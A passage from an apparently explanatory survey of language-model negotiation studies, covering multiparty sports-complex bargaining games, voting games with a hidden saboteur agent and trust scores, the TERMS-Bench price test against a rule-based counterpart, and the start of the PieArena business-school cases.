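A proposal also has to beat the other side's outside offer. Cosentino and colleagues found that models given their counterpart's preferences worked them out accurately and early in their reasoning, but didn't reliably get better results. They often conceded what the other side wanted without asking for something valuable in return. In the furniture game, Ana would do this if she realised that Ben loves the chairs and offered him both without asking for the rug. If he kept the rug, she would end up with 50 points, 25 fewer than her outside offer.

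Ali (2026), in *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining*, distinguishes refusing a bad deal from proposing a good one. Qwen3-Next-80B played three representatives, each for a different group. One requested a plan, another chose which of four plans to put to a vote, and a single no vote gave every group its fallback payoff. Two of the four plans would have left every group better off.

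The representatives voted correctly on all 120 offers. They approved all 37 that helped everyone, and each voted no whenever an offer would have reduced their group's points. The proposers did much worse, although they could see all the payoffs and had a reminder that they needed three yes votes. They got a mutually beneficial plan approved in only 6 of 60 games, while picking plans at random would have led them to propose one about half the time. Showing the proposer how many groups would gain from each plan raised the number approved to 31.

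## Agreements among several parties

The representatives in Ali's experiment needed a unanimous vote, so no plan could pass at one group's expense. Many committees decide by majority, often with a veto for one or two members. A deal can then pass even if it leaves somebody worse off than walking away would have, and the scorer has to decide whether to count that as success.

### Six parties and a sports complex

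Abdelnabi, Gomaa and colleagues (2023), in *Cooperation, Competition, and Maliciousness*, turned HarborCo, an exercise for teaching negotiation, into a game for six language model agents. In one version, a company named Eventix wants to build a coastal sports complex in Aberdeen. The other parties are the Ministry of Culture and Sport, the city's governor, the local workers' union, a group of neighbouring cities that expect to lose tourists, and an environmental group, the Green Alliance. They have to settle five issues:

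- the ministry's grant to Eventix (£2 billion, £1.5 billion, £1 billion or nothing)
- where the buildings go (offshore, mixed or onshore)
- the effect on local wildlife (some harm, a preserved balance or an improvement)
- compensation for the neighbouring cities (from £400 million down to nothing, in steps of £100 million)
- the union's share of the jobs (all of them, a 2:1 ratio, a 1:1 ratio or no preference)

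There are 720 possible deals. Each party's brief includes a secret score sheet on which its best deal is worth 100 points. The neighbouring cities can get 60 points from compensation alone, while the Green Alliance cares only about wildlife and location. Each party also has a minimum score that represents its BATNA, since it receives that score if the talks fail.

Eventix opens with the deal it likes best. The six agents then speak four times each, in random order, and see only the last six messages. Eventix then proposes a final deal, and a program compares it with each party's minimum. The deal passes if it satisfies at least five parties, including Eventix and the ministry, which both have a veto.

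Suppose Eventix proposes a grant of £1.5 billion, a mixed location, a preserved balance for wildlife, £200 million in compensation and a 2:1 ratio of union jobs.

| Party | Grant | Location | Wildlife | Compensation | Jobs | Total | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eventix | 29 | 8 | 7 | 10 | 5 | 59 | 55 |
| Ministry | 26 | 11 | 20 | 15 | 2 | 74 | 65 |
| Neighbouring cities | 8 | 4 | 0 | 30 | 8 | 50 | 31 |
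| Green Alliance | 0 | 22 | 25 | 0 | 0 | 47 | 50 |
| Governor | 30 | 8 | 8 | 4 | 18 | 68 | 30 |
| Workers' union | 20 | 20 | 0 | 6 | 35 | 81 | 50 |

The deal passes with five parties in favour, so it counts as a success in the game, even though the Green Alliance ends up 3 points below its BATNA and would have done better by walking away.

Eventix could win the Green Alliance over by promising to improve conditions for wildlife, but it would lose 7 points and fall to 52, below its minimum. If it also cuts the union ratio to 1:1, it regains 5 points and ends at 57. The ministry then has 81 points, the Green Alliance 77, the union 71, the governor 54 and the neighbouring cities 48, so all six do better than they would without a deal. These totals exclude a 10-point bonus that Eventix receives if everyone agrees. Most of the loss falls on the governor and the union, but both stay above their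 minimums. To find this trade, Eventix has to learn that the Green Alliance is only just short of its minimum and that the union can lose points and still accept.

### Success rates and what moved them

Every agent's brief included an instruction to be very open to compromise, so the game tests agents that are explicitly told to cooperate. The models date from 2024 or earlier, and their scores are now of historical interest.

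| Model | Final deal passed | Final deal satisfied all six | Eventix proposed a passing deal at some point | Proposals below the proposer's own minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 81% | 33% | 100% | 1.4% |
| Llama 2 70B | 76% | 19% | 95% | 11% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 65% | 17% | 95% | 11% |
| Llama 3 70B | 60% | 21% | 100% | 4% |
| Llama 2 13B | 57% | 10% | 82% | 16% |
| Gemini Pro | 45% | 0% | 70% | 13% |
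| GPT-3.5 | 20% | 8% | 33% | 19% |

With GPT-4, a deal passed in 81 percent of games, but in 48 percent of games one party would have been better off without the deal that passed. Only 33 percent of games ended in a deal that every party had reason to sign. A committee may be entitled to outvote a member, but then the 81 percent measures how often the group could assemble a large enough coalition.

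With Llama 3, Eventix found a passing deal in every game but ended 40 percent of them with a proposal that failed. Early offers aren't binding in this game, so an agent can find a good deal and then abandon it. Each model played only about 20 games, so small differences, such as the one between 81 and 76 percent, are meaningless.

The wording of the prompt mattered as much as the model. Abdelnabi and colleagues varied which reasoning steps the agents had to write out before speaking. When GPT-4 had to score earlier proposals, infer the others' preferences, list three candidate deals, choose one and plan ahead, it succeeded in 15 percent of games. It reached its 81 percent with a shorter prompt that left out the scoring and the list of candidates. The longer prompt eliminated arithmetic mistakes but made agents favour deals that scored well for themselves. Removing the step about other parties'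 preferences from the shorter prompt lowered success to 60 percent.

They then used GPT-4's best prompt to test the open models, which may have disadvantaged those models. Pollo et al. (2025), in *[Re] Benchmarking LLM Capabilities in Negotiation Through Scoreable Games*, tested a wider range of models and said the original comparison of prompts was not thorough enough. Pollo et al. also judged some comparisons between models unfair, because performance varied by measure and depended on the prompt.

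GPT-4's success also depended on the size of the group. It found a deal that satisfied everyone in 90 percent of games with three parties, 81 percent with four, 66 percent with five and 33 percent with six. Raising the minimums so that only 17 deals could pass instead of 55 cut its success rate from 81 to 30 percent.

One weak negotiator could make a deal fail for the whole group. When GPT-3.5 played the party Eventix and GPT-4 played all the others, 50 percent of final deals passed. GPT-3.5 often proposed deals below Eventix's minimum, and such a deal fails even if it suits every other party.

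### A greedy or hostile party

Abdelnabi and colleagues also gave some agents different goals. A greedy agent had to maximise its own score while still aiming for a deal. A hostile agent scored 150 points if the talks collapsed and at most 100 from any deal. In its instructions, the researchers suggested isolating one party by pushing for terms that this party would oppose and others might support.

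| Game, with GPT-4 in every role | Final deal passed | Satisfied all six |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone open to compromise | 81% | 33% |
| Two greedy parties that favour the project | 65% | 15% |
| Hostile party that picks its own target | 63% | – |
| Hostile party with an assigned target | 58% | – |
| Greedy environmental group | 57% | 30% |
| Greedy company | 27% | 9% |

A greedy party did the most damage when it was the company that makes the final proposal, because no other party can correct a bad one. A greedy party without that power could still move the group towards its demands. In one game, the agents had come to favour onshore building and an improvement for wildlife, which together give the Green Alliance all 100 of its points. Eventix had conceded so much that, by its own calculation, the deal was worth 49 points to it, 6 below its minimum. It hoped that the bonus for a unanimous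 vote would raise this to 59, and according to the score sheets, all five other parties would have accepted.

The hostile agent was often easy to spot because its proposals went against what most of the group wanted. Other agents tended to side with the majority. The hostile agent did better when it was assigned a target, especially when it shared some preferences with Eventix and the ministry and could form a coalition with them. The target then got a lower score from the final deal.

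Part of the drop from 81 to around 60 percent may come from the scoring. In the ordinary game, a deal can leave out any one of the four parties that lack a veto and still pass. In the hostile game, it can leave out only the saboteur, so fewer deals can succeed even if the saboteur has no influence on the talks.

### One agent without the others

A high success rate suggests that the agents exchanged information and worked out a compromise. García, Hájková and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducibility Study of Cooperation, Competition, and Maliciousness*, tested this by giving one agent the company's brief and its opening deal and having it propose a final deal without hearing from anyone. In one condition the agent answered immediately, and in another it revised its proposal over six steps.

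| Model and prompt | Six agents talking | One agent, six steps | One agent, one step |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, shorter prompt | 80% | 80% | 90% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B, shorter prompt | 60% | Passed | Passed |
| GPT-4o mini, full prompt | 70% | 30% | – |
| Qwen 2.5 32B, full prompt | 100% | 100% | – |

The figures are the share of final deals that passed, with ten runs per condition. Qwen working alone produced the same answer every time, so each of its solo results amounts to one observation. With the full prompt, the GPT-4o mini group succeeded seven times and the lone agent three times, but that difference could easily be chance.

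The lone agent could do this well because the public description reveals much of what the others want. For example, the environmental group fears for local animals, and other cities are asking for compensation. Similarly, in the original study, GPT-4 correctly guessed 61 percent of the other parties' preferred options before the parties exchanged any messages. In the worked example, Eventix could have reached its passing deal just by avoiding the extreme options on every issue.

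Guessing preferences takes some skill. García and colleagues count 77 passing deals among the 720, so a random choice would succeed about 11 percent of the time. But the company's agent can do the guessing alone, so success in this game need not show cooperation between agents. The other five agents don't vote, because the program accepts for them whenever a deal reaches their minimum. They can only try to influence the company's final proposal.

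García and colleagues suspect that the company either ignores the other agents' messages or learns nothing new from them. That seems too strong as a general conclusion. The greedy Green Alliance shows that messages can change what GPT-4 proposes. In the reproduction's greedy games, Qwen's group succeeded in 30 percent of runs, while the lone agent never succeeded.

Communication might also help more when a deal must satisfy all six parties. The obvious compromise gives the Green Alliance 47 points when it needs 50, and an outsider would have trouble guessing that a mixed location and a preserved balance fall just short. With the shorter prompt, Qwen's group found a unanimous deal in three of ten games, while Qwen alone found none. GPT-4o mini's group also found none.

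In their reproduction, García and colleagues also criticize the base game, concluding that agents have no collective reason to keep improving a passing deal. They find that 62 of the 77 passing deals are on the Pareto front, which means that no other deal would help one party without hurting another. But they also report that the average score across parties ranges from 51.5 to 69.8 points among these deals. If the designer treats points as comparable across parties, moving from the worst passing deal to the best would add about 110 points to the six parties' total, even though some parties might lose.

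They also found errors in the original code. It counted 55 passing deals instead of 77, inconsistently accepted scores equal to the minimum, and sometimes failed to read a deal when an agent described it in words. The original success rates are therefore approximate.

### Five parties that vote

A later experiment changed the game so that agents had to cast their own votes. *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* has five parties take turns proposing a complete package on five issues. After each proposal, the other four vote without seeing one another's votes. A package passes with four votes, including the proposer's own, and the first to pass ends the game. If none passes within 15 rounds, everyone receives their BATNA.

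The agents have different roles. General agents are pragmatic deal-makers who should accept a package if it clears their BATNA and includes one or two of their top options. Hard bargainers should normally reject a package that only just clears their BATNA, and settle for one only when they are convinced the others have nothing more to give. The adversary secretly wants the talks to fail, and has a cover identity with plausible priorities. It is told that an agent who constantly blocks deals loses influence, and that a no vote matters only when it changes the result.

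The main setting has two general agents, two hard bargainers and one adversary. The voting rule allows one dissenter, but the adversary can be that dissenter, so the four honest parties usually all have to agree. Very few of the 1,024 possible packages meet all four of their BATNAs.

Each group played a series of 20 different games, and the researchers repeated the series ten times, for a total of 200 games per model. In the baseline below, agents had no memory of earlier games.

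| Model | Games with an agreement | Agreements in which someone accepted less than its BATNA | Other agreements, as a share of all games | Average surplus per honest party |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-Mini, no reasoning | 99.5% | 67.8% | 32.0% | 4.8 |
| GPT-5.4-Mini, reasoning | 95.5% | 14.7% | 81.5% | 16.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, reasoning | 94.5% | 0.5% | 94.0% | 17.5 |
| Grok-4.1-Fast, no reasoning | 66.5% | 45.9% | 36.0% | 7.2 |
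| Gemini-2.5-Flash, reasoning | 47.0% | 0% | 47.0% | 8.6 |
| Grok-4.1-Fast, reasoning | 41.5% | 0% | 41.5% | 7.8 |

The percentages in the third column are shares of agreements. GPT-5.4-Mini without reasoning reached 199 agreements in 200 games, and 135 of those 199 is 67.8 percent. The figure can't be a share of all 200 games, because that would be 135.6 games. The two shares differ more for Grok without reasoning, where 45.9 percent of agreements is only 30.5 percent of games.

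The fourth column subtracts these invalid agreements. It is an upper limit on the share of valid agreements, because a package can also pass over one honest party's objection if the adversary votes for it.

GPT-5.4-Mini without reasoning has the highest deal rate in the table, but the lowest once invalid agreements are removed. Counting an impasse as zero, honest parties gained an average surplus of 4.8 points per game with GPT-5.4-Mini and 8.6 with Gemini, although Gemini reached fewer than half as many deals. When Gemini reached a deal, each honest party gained about 18 points on average.

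Reasoning had different effects on the two models tested with and without it. It cut GPT-5.4-Mini's invalid agreements from 135 to 28 and raised its other agreements from 64 to 163. For Grok, it eliminated all 61 invalid agreements but added only 11 other agreements, so impasses replaced most of the invalid ones.

Every game contained a package that all the honest parties could have accepted, so those impasses weren't prudent refusals. Gemini's hard bargainers rejected 72 percent of the packages that cleared their own BATNA, and Grok's rejected 81 percent. Their briefs encouraged them to hold out, so it is hard to tell whether they judged poorly or followed instructions. The sports-complex game could not have revealed this behaviour, because its program would have changed those rejections to acceptances.

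### Why spotting the adversary wasn't enough

The researchers then let agents carry trust scores from one game to the next. Each score started at 0.5, and after each game every agent privately scored each counterpart between 0 and 1. The researchers focused on the reasoning versions of Gemini and Grok, which respected their BATNAs and had room to improve.

They compared three ways to produce the scores. Agents could choose their own criteria, follow a rubric of five measures such as how often a party cast a deciding no vote, or count positive and negative events and leave the calculation to a program. With g for accumulated good evidence and b for bad, the program sets

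trust = (g + 1) / (g + b + 2).

Each game adds one unit of evidence in total, and the program multiplies older evidence by 0.9. If an agent reports three positive events and one negative event about a counterpart in the first game, the positive evidence g is 0.75, the negative evidence b is 0.25 and trust rises to 0.58. If the second game brings only positive events, g becomes 1.675, b becomes 0.225 and trust reaches 0.69.

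All three methods worked quickly. By the fifth game in the main setting, honest agents ranked the adversary below every other party in 82.5 to 100 percent of assessments. The table shows how often groups reached agreement when agents chose their own criteria for trust. Some agents received only the scores, while others also received advice on how to use them. The researchers ran a second set of games with one hard bargainer and three general agents.

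| Model and group | No trust scores | Scores only | Scores and advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok, two hard bargainers | 41.5% | 46.5% | 53.5% |
| Grok, one hard bargainer | 45.5% | 45.0% | 68.5% |
| Gemini, two hard bargainers | 47.0% | 47.0% | 47.0% |
| Gemini, one hard bargainer | 36.5% | 48.5% | 52.5% |

Trust scores without advice did not produce a statistically significant gain in agreement under any of the three methods. The researchers call the unused value of these scores the trust–agreement gap, which is the difference between how often a model agrees now and how often it could agree with the same scores under the best possible instruction. Nobody can test every instruction, but the gap is at least as large as the gain from any instruction that raises agreement.

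To measure the gap, the researchers took the scores Grok had formed without advice and replayed them to agents that had advice. In the games with one hard bargainer, agreement rose from 35.5 to 66.0 percent when agents used the program's scores. The agents had the same information about whom to trust, so the gap was at least 30.5 percentage points. Better use of that information would have avoided nearly half of the impasses.

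The advice supplied much of the agents' strategy. The researchers told proposers to count the votes they could win, and pointed out that a party who always blocks uses up the only rejection a deal can survive. They also told voters that waiting for such a party might leave them worse off than settling with those they trusted. Grok needed real trust scores as well as this advice. With one hard bargainer, the agreement rate was 68.5 percent when agents formed scores by their own criteria. With the same advice, it was 49.0 percent when every score was fixed at 0.5 and 55.5 percent when scores were random.

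The transcripts show that, without it, agents often failed to agree on a package that an honest party had proposed and every honest party could accept, because one hard bargainer voted no alongside the adversary. In the main setting, this happened in around 90 percent of Gemini's failed games with trust scores and in up to 48 percent of Grok's. The hard bargainer had usually identified the adversary, but it recognised in only 0.8 percent of these cases that its own vote would decide the result because the adversary was certain to vote no.

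Suppose a hard bargainer with a BATNA of 67 points can accept a package worth 77 or hold out for one worth 92. Holding out risks 10 points for a chance to gain 15, so it raises the bargainer's expected score only if the better package has more than a 40 percent chance of passing. An agent that overlooks the adversary's vote will overestimate that chance, because it will assume the better package can still pass if another party rejects it.

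Personality instructions also affected whom agents trusted. When Grok agents chose their own criteria and had advice, hard bargainers gave the adversary an average trust score of 0.56, compared with 0.31 from general agents. Hard bargainers often took its steady refusals as reliability, while general agents took them as unwillingness to cooperate. The program and the rubric largely removed this difference by giving all agents the same definition of trust.

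Gemini formed the most accurate scores, but it ignored or set aside its trust in the proposer in 74 to 94 percent of its deciding rejections. Cosentino and colleagues found a similar gap in two-party talks, where models understood their counterpart's priorities but did not reach better deals as a result.

Other models barely had this difficulty. DeepSeek-V4-Flash reached agreement in 94.5 percent of games without any trust scores, and its successful games took 7 rounds on average. Gemini and Grok needed more than 12 of the 15 available rounds when they succeeded, so some of their impasses may have come from running out of time. But more rounds might not have helped, because agents could have waited longer to settle. In round 8 of one game, an agent rejected a package because it was "way too early to settle".

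## Bargaining against a simulated counterpart with known limits

When two language models miss a possible deal, it is often hard to tell which was at fault. In *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem by replacing one model with a program. In their test, TERMS-Bench, a model bargains with the program over a single price, normally between 0 and 100, for up to ten rounds.

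The tested agent plays the buyer or the seller and receives a reservation value. Both sides get zero if talks fail, so the reservation value serves as a BATNA.

The program has its own limit, a level of urgency between 0 and 1, and a stance (conciliatory, neutral or aggressive). The evaluator knows all three, but the agent can't see them. The program chooses every offer and decides whether to accept. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 then puts the decision into words but cannot change it.

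### How the program bargains

Suppose the agent is a seller with a limit of 40. The program is a neutral buyer with a limit of 70 and an urgency of 0.5. It never offers or accepts more than 70. If the agent asks for a price p of 70 or less in round k, and has not been conceding, the program's chance of accepting is

1 / (1 + e^(−g)), where g = 6(70 − p)/100 + urgency − 2(1 − √(k/10)).

A lower price, a more urgent buyer or a later round raises the chance of a deal. At a price of 69, the chance is 31 percent in the first round and 49 percent in the fifth. An agent that kept asking for 69 would have about a 93 percent chance of selling within five rounds, and a sale would give it 29 of the 30 points of surplus.

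If the program declines, it counters by moving part of the way towards its limit. This buyer covers about 26 percent of the remaining distance each time, so apart from some random noise, it would follow an offer of 40 with 47.8 and then 53.6. The steps get smaller if the agent has been conceding quickly. With some settings, an aggressive buyer stops raising its offer when the seller has been coming down by 10 points a round.

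From the fifth round, the program may also end the negotiation, but only if the agent's current price is beyond the program's limit. It never does so because an offer is unfair or a message is rude.

### Three regimes and six families

Each agent plays 1,800 episodes, 600 under each of three regimes. In the first, the two limits overlap, so a deal is possible. The second uses the same limits but makes the program more urgent, to see whether the agent takes advantage of the time pressure. In the third, the seller's limit is above the buyer's, so no deal is possible, which leaves 1,200 feasible episodes.

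The program also comes in six versions, which Zhang and colleagues call families. Agents aren't told which one they face.

| Family | What drives its prices | What its messages reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Candid | Mostly its own urgency and stance | Its stance, fairly reliably |
| Taciturn | Same as Candid | Nothing, the tone is always neutral |
| Expressive | More strongly, the agent's recent offers | Its stance, fairly reliably |
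| Strategic | Same as Expressive | Nothing, the tone is always neutral |
| Stochastic | A mixture, with a lot of random noise | Its stance, unreliably |
| Adversarial | Hard bargaining, with an aggressive stance 80 percent of the time | Constant pressure |

Each combination of regime and family has 100 episodes. The agent is the buyer in half of them and the seller in the rest, and each side opens equally often.

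Every model faces the same 1,800 combinations of limits, urgency and stance, and the program follows the same rules each time. If one agent closes deals that another misses, a more stubborn opponent can't be the reason. The talks do diverge, but only because the program reacts to each agent's offers. In one group of episodes, the standard deviation of the program's average price across the 13 models was 0.8 points in the second round and 3.4 points by the fourth.

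### Surplus and the deal rate

Zhang and colleagues use three measures of an agent's performance in feasible episodes:

- Deal rate = deals ÷ feasible episodes.
- Share per deal = the average, over all deals, of the agent's surplus ÷ the width of the ZOPA.
- Overall share = the same average over all feasible episodes, counting an impasse as zero.

The overall share is the deal rate multiplied by the average share per deal, because impasses add nothing to the total. Claude Opus 4.6 closed 1,192 of 1,200 feasible deals, or 99.3 percent, and kept an average of 0.699 of the surplus in each. Its overall share was therefore 0.993 × 0.699 = 0.694, the highest of the 13 models.

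The table shows eight of the models and three simple rules that concede 1, 10 or 30 percent of the remaining distance to their own limit with each offer.

| Agent | Deal rate, feasible episodes | Share per deal | Overall share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99.3% | 0.699 | 0.694 |
| GLM-5.1 | 95.1% | 0.721 | 0.686 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.2% | 0.672 | 0.660 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99.7% | 0.641 | 0.639 |
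| GPT-5.5 | 99.2% | 0.611 | 0.606 |
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4% | 0.535 | 0.531 |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro | 99.9% | 0.523 | 0.522 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 52.2% | 0.363 | 0.189 |
| Concede 30% | 99.9% | 0.387 | 0.387 |
| Concede 10% | 94.5% | 0.307 | 0.290 |
| Concede 1% | 92.2% | 0.296 | 0.273 |

Apart from GPT-4o-mini, an older and smaller model, every model closed at least 95 percent of the feasible deals. The deal rate therefore does little to distinguish the 2026 models in this test, while their overall shares range from 0.522 to 0.694. *PrefBench*, a test in which a model sells customised vehicles to simulated buyers, similarly shows that a seller can close many deals and still price badly.

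The simple rules closed nearly as many deals as the models, and the rule that concedes 30 percent matched the best model. The rule that barely concedes still reached a deal 92.2 percent of the time, almost always by accepting one of the program's offers. The program keeps conceding towards its limit, so an agent that waits and can recognise an acceptable price will usually get a deal. A deal rate of 99 percent against this program is therefore weak evidence that a model could do the same against a stubborn opponent.

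GPT-4o-mini did worse than all three rules because it missed 574 feasible deals, each time by ending the talks itself. In one episode it was a seller with a limit of 30.9, facing a buyer who could pay 51.6. It opened at 90, received one counter-offer and left.

GLM-5.1 missed deals for a different reason. It closed every feasible deal as a buyer but only 90.2 percent as a seller, where it kept a larger share of each deal. Twelve of the 13 models kept more per deal as sellers than as buyers, and none closed more deals as a seller. Harder bargaining by sellers may explain both patterns, although Zhang and colleagues can't rule out that the price range leaves sellers more room.

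An agent's larger share doesn't necessarily mean it cooperated better. In a price negotiation, any deal inside the ZOPA creates the full joint surplus. Doubao missed one feasible deal and Claude Opus 4.6 missed eight, so the pairs that included Doubao earned slightly more joint surplus. Claude still ranks far higher because it kept more of the surplus for itself and left less for the simulated counterpart.

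Another experiment shows that the two aims can conflict. Zhang and colleagues used an automatic method to rewrite the strategy advice in GPT-5's prompt, scoring each version on the surplus it captured, with a perfect score for walking away when no deal was possible. On 1,800 test episodes, the average score rose from 0.674 to 0.776. The share of all episodes that ended in agreement fell by about 7 percentage points from roughly 66 percent, which was close to the maximum possible. The agent with the rewritten advice wasted more joint surplus because it gave up around one feasible deal in ten to get better prices in the others.

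### When no deal is possible

The 13 models made one false agreement in a total of 7,800 infeasible episodes, and it was by Qwen3.6-Plus. The program makes false agreements difficult, which makes this low count less impressive.

Suppose the agent is a buyer with a limit of 50 and the program is a seller with a limit of 60. Two careless language models might agree on 55, each losing 5. The program would refuse 55, so the agent can reach a false agreement only by paying at least 60, a loss of 10 or more. The prompt also forbids the agent from accepting a price above its limit, and each turn the agent sees what it would gain or lose by accepting the current offer.

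If the agent offers 55 anyway, the program rejects the offer and the episode counts as a correct impasse. Zhang and colleagues catch such mistakes by recording every time an agent offers or accepts a price worse than its own limit. They also record whether the agent or the program ended the talks.

| Model | Left the talks itself, infeasible episodes | Broke its own limit, infeasible episodes | Deal rate, feasible episodes |
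|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5.7% | 0% | 99.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7.7% | 0% | 99.7% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 15.0% | 6.2% | 98.2% |
| GLM-5.1 | 19.0% | 4.0% | 95.1% |
| Grok 4.20 | 44.3% | 4.5% | 99.1% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 50.7% | 0% | 97.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 0% | 52.2% |

Qwen broke its limit in 37 infeasible episodes, but only one of them ended in a deal. More might have if the counterpart had been a language model willing to split the difference. The main results give Qwen's rate as 2.06 percent because they also count the 1,200 feasible episodes, where it never broke its limit. The same is true of GLM and Grok. All three models broke their limits only when no deal was available, which is when a limit matters most.

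In most episodes where no deal was possible, the stronger models kept negotiating until the program ended the talks. They may have failed to recognise this, or recognised it and stayed anyway. An agent gets zero from failed talks whenever they end, so it loses nothing by waiting, although its prompt includes an instruction to leave when further bargaining is unlikely to help. Staying would be a clearer mistake if the agent's alternative lost value with each round, as an outside offer can.

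GPT-4o-mini's perfect exit rate when no deal was possible is no better as evidence, because the model also left almost half the episodes in which a deal was possible. Kimi K2.6 distinguished the two situations better. It left about half of the episodes with no possible deal and only about 20 of the 1,200 with one, and it never broke its limit.

Zhang and colleagues also ran eleven of the models on episodes based on the price histories of 831 Amazon products. The ranking by surplus was similar, with a rank correlation of 0.90, and no model made a false agreement. They conclude that product information made impossible deals easier to recognise. Their evidence doesn't support this, because they compared the new false-agreement rate with the old rate of agents leaving on their own. False agreements were already almost absent from the original test.

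A commercial version, in which the agent buys goods for resale, comes closer to giving agents a real BATNA because walking away has a nonzero payoff. That payoff is slightly negative in feasible scenarios and slightly positive in infeasible ones, so an agent that saw whether it was positive would know whether a deal was possible.

GPT-4o-mini ended 66 percent of these scenarios without a deal and lost money on 32.6 percent of the deals it did sign. Claude Opus 4.6 lost money on none of its deals. GPT-4o-mini never broke its limit in the main test, but that good record didn't carry over to these scenarios, where profit depended on resale value and costs.

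### Giving the agent better information

An agent could get a poor price because it misjudged the other side, or because it judged correctly but bargained badly. To tell these apart, Zhang and colleagues gave some agents a statistical estimate of the program's limit, urgency and stance, calculated from the program's rules, and gave others the true values. They compared the results with a reference strategy computed for this program.

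Suppose an agent earns 10 points on average, 11 when given the estimate and 14 when given the true values, while the reference strategy earns 15. Of the 5-point gap, 20 percent comes from the agent's poor estimates, 60 percent from uncertainty that remains even with a good estimate, and 20 percent from failing to act on known facts.

For Claude Opus 4.6, the three figures were 18, 53 and 29 percent. The statistical estimate closed only 1 percent of the gap for Claude Opus 4.7, but with the true values the model beat the reference strategy, so that strategy can't be the best possible play. GPT-4o-mini did slightly worse with the estimate, and 98 percent of its much larger gap remained even when it knew everything about the program.

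In a separate experiment, GPT-5 and GPT-4o-mini received the information in stages. The table gives their overall surplus shares when they saw the program's prices but not its messages.

| What the agent knew about the program | GPT-5 | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 0.558 | 0.201 |
| Its rules | 0.610 | 0.165 |
| Its rules and family | 0.608 | 0.141 |
| Its rules, family, urgency and stance | 0.636 | 0.145 |
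| All of the above and its limit | 0.967 | 0.182 |

GPT-5 gained far more from knowing the counterpart's limit than from everything else combined. Once it knew the most a buyer would pay, it could ask for slightly less and wait, like the seller asking for 69 in the earlier example. GPT-4o-mini could also report the limit almost perfectly when asked to estimate it, but got no benefit from knowing it. Cosentino and colleagues found a gap between understanding a counterpart and bargaining well, and GPT-5's result shows that this gap doesn't affect every model, at least when the useful fact is a single number.

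The information mostly changed who got the surplus. GPT-5's deal rate rose only from about 98 percent to almost 100 percent, while the program's share of each deal fell from 43 percent to 3 percent. Here the program reveals its limit and gets nothing in return, whereas revealing both limits might help two people or two language models find a deal they would otherwise miss.

### Why informative messages lowered surplus

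The paired families test whether agents use the information in the program's messages. Candid and Taciturn set prices by the same rules, as do Expressive and Strategic, but only Candid and Expressive send messages that reflect their stance. An agent that uses this information well should do better against those two.

Overall surplus share fell for all 13 models, by between 0.009 for GPT-5.4 and 0.072 for GPT-5.5. For nine models, the drop was too large to attribute to chance. Zhang and colleagues think that friendly messages led agents to concede too much, while pressure made their bargaining brittle.

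Three models then bargained without any messages from the program. Claude Opus 4.6 and Grok 4.20 each kept about 0.04 more of the surplus per deal than they had with messages, and their deal rates hardly changed. GPT-4o-mini also gained a little, but that could be chance. In the experiment that revealed information in stages, it usually did slightly better with messages.

The exception was the Strategic family, against which Claude and GPT-4o-mini did somewhat worse without messages. Zhang and colleagues argue that the messages are the only informative signal from that family. That is hard to reconcile with the family's design, which keeps every message neutral in tone. Chance may be the better explanation, since each model played only 40 episodes against this family without messages.

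In the Amazon version, all eleven models lost less from informative messages than before, and three lost nothing. A familiar reference price may have given the agents a firmer basis for bargaining than the other side's tone.

If an agent buys supplies for a company, conceding in response to friendly messages is a weakness because it loses the company money. But it makes little difference to the two sides' combined gains, because the deals still happen and the simulated counterpart gets what the agent gives up. Such an agent may do worse in this test and still be easy to cooperate with.

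### What a program leaves out

Failures can be blamed on the agent partly because the program ignores much of what an agent can do. Its decisions depend on prices, the round and its own settings, not on what the agent writes. An agent that explains why it can't go lower, asks an honest question or offers to reveal its limit if the other side does the same will get a suitable reply, but the reply won't affect the deal.

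A model also risks less by making greedy offers here than The Art of the Deal did in the MIT competition. The TERMS-Bench program keeps negotiating however many one-sided offers it receives, as long as they stay within its limit, whereas two language models may walk away even when both would gain from a deal. Testing against a program with fixed rules also can't measure how often one model would push another into a loss, as o3 did in the experiment by Bergemann and colleagues.

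The program also does not represent a typical human negotiator. Zhang and colleagues based its behaviour on research about first offers, concessions and deadlines, but did not fit it to records of real bargaining. Their next steps include studies with people and negotiations over several issues. Because price is the only issue here, an agent cannot trade one issue for another to make both sides better off.

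The prompt gives the agent little reason to look after the other side. It instructs the agent to maximise its own expected payoff, warns that large early concessions invite exploitation, and states that the counterpart is simulated. An agent that leaves this counterpart with 3 percent of the surplus is following those instructions well, and the result is weak evidence of how the same model would treat a person or another company's agent.

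## Business-school cases played by models and students

In PieArena, Zhu and colleagues had language models bargain with copies of themselves, other models and business students, rather than with a program. They adapted the cases from MBA negotiation courses. They released the first results in February 2026 and revised them in November.

### Six cases

| Case | What the two sides negotiate | Is a deal possible? | Who plays |
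|---|---|---|---|
| SnyderMed | A job offer | Yes | Two students, or a model and its copy |
| Hire Talent | A job offer with seven issues | Yes | Two different models, or a student and GPT-5 |
| IP License | Payments for an invention | Yes | Two different models |
| Service Quote | The price of a contractor's work | Yes | Two different models |
| Main Street | The price of a small property | Yes | A student and GPT-5 |
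| Site Purchase | The price of a site with disputed future use | No | A model and its copy |

Each side has a private brief with its own payoffs and BATNA, and the talks last at most six rounds. The final terms the two sides submit must match each other and follow the rules of the case, such as a cap on bonuses.

The job offers combine sums of money, such as salary, with choices such as location and start date, so the two sides can trade one term for another. IP License allows a different kind of trade, based on disagreement about the future. A firm pays an inventor a fixed sum now and a bonus if regulators approve the invention. If the firm thinks approval has a 10 percent chance and the inventor thinks it has a 60 percent chance, a $10 million bonus has an expected cost of $1 million to the firm and an expected value of $6 million to the inventor. If the inventor accepts $3 million less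 upfront for that bonus, the firm expects to gain $2 million and the inventor $3 million.

The two estimates can't both be right. If the firm's estimate is correct, the inventor has given up $3 million for something worth $1 million. The joint surplus in this case therefore measures whether the agents found a trade that both sides expect to benefit from, even though it may not leave both better off.

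### The case with no possible deal

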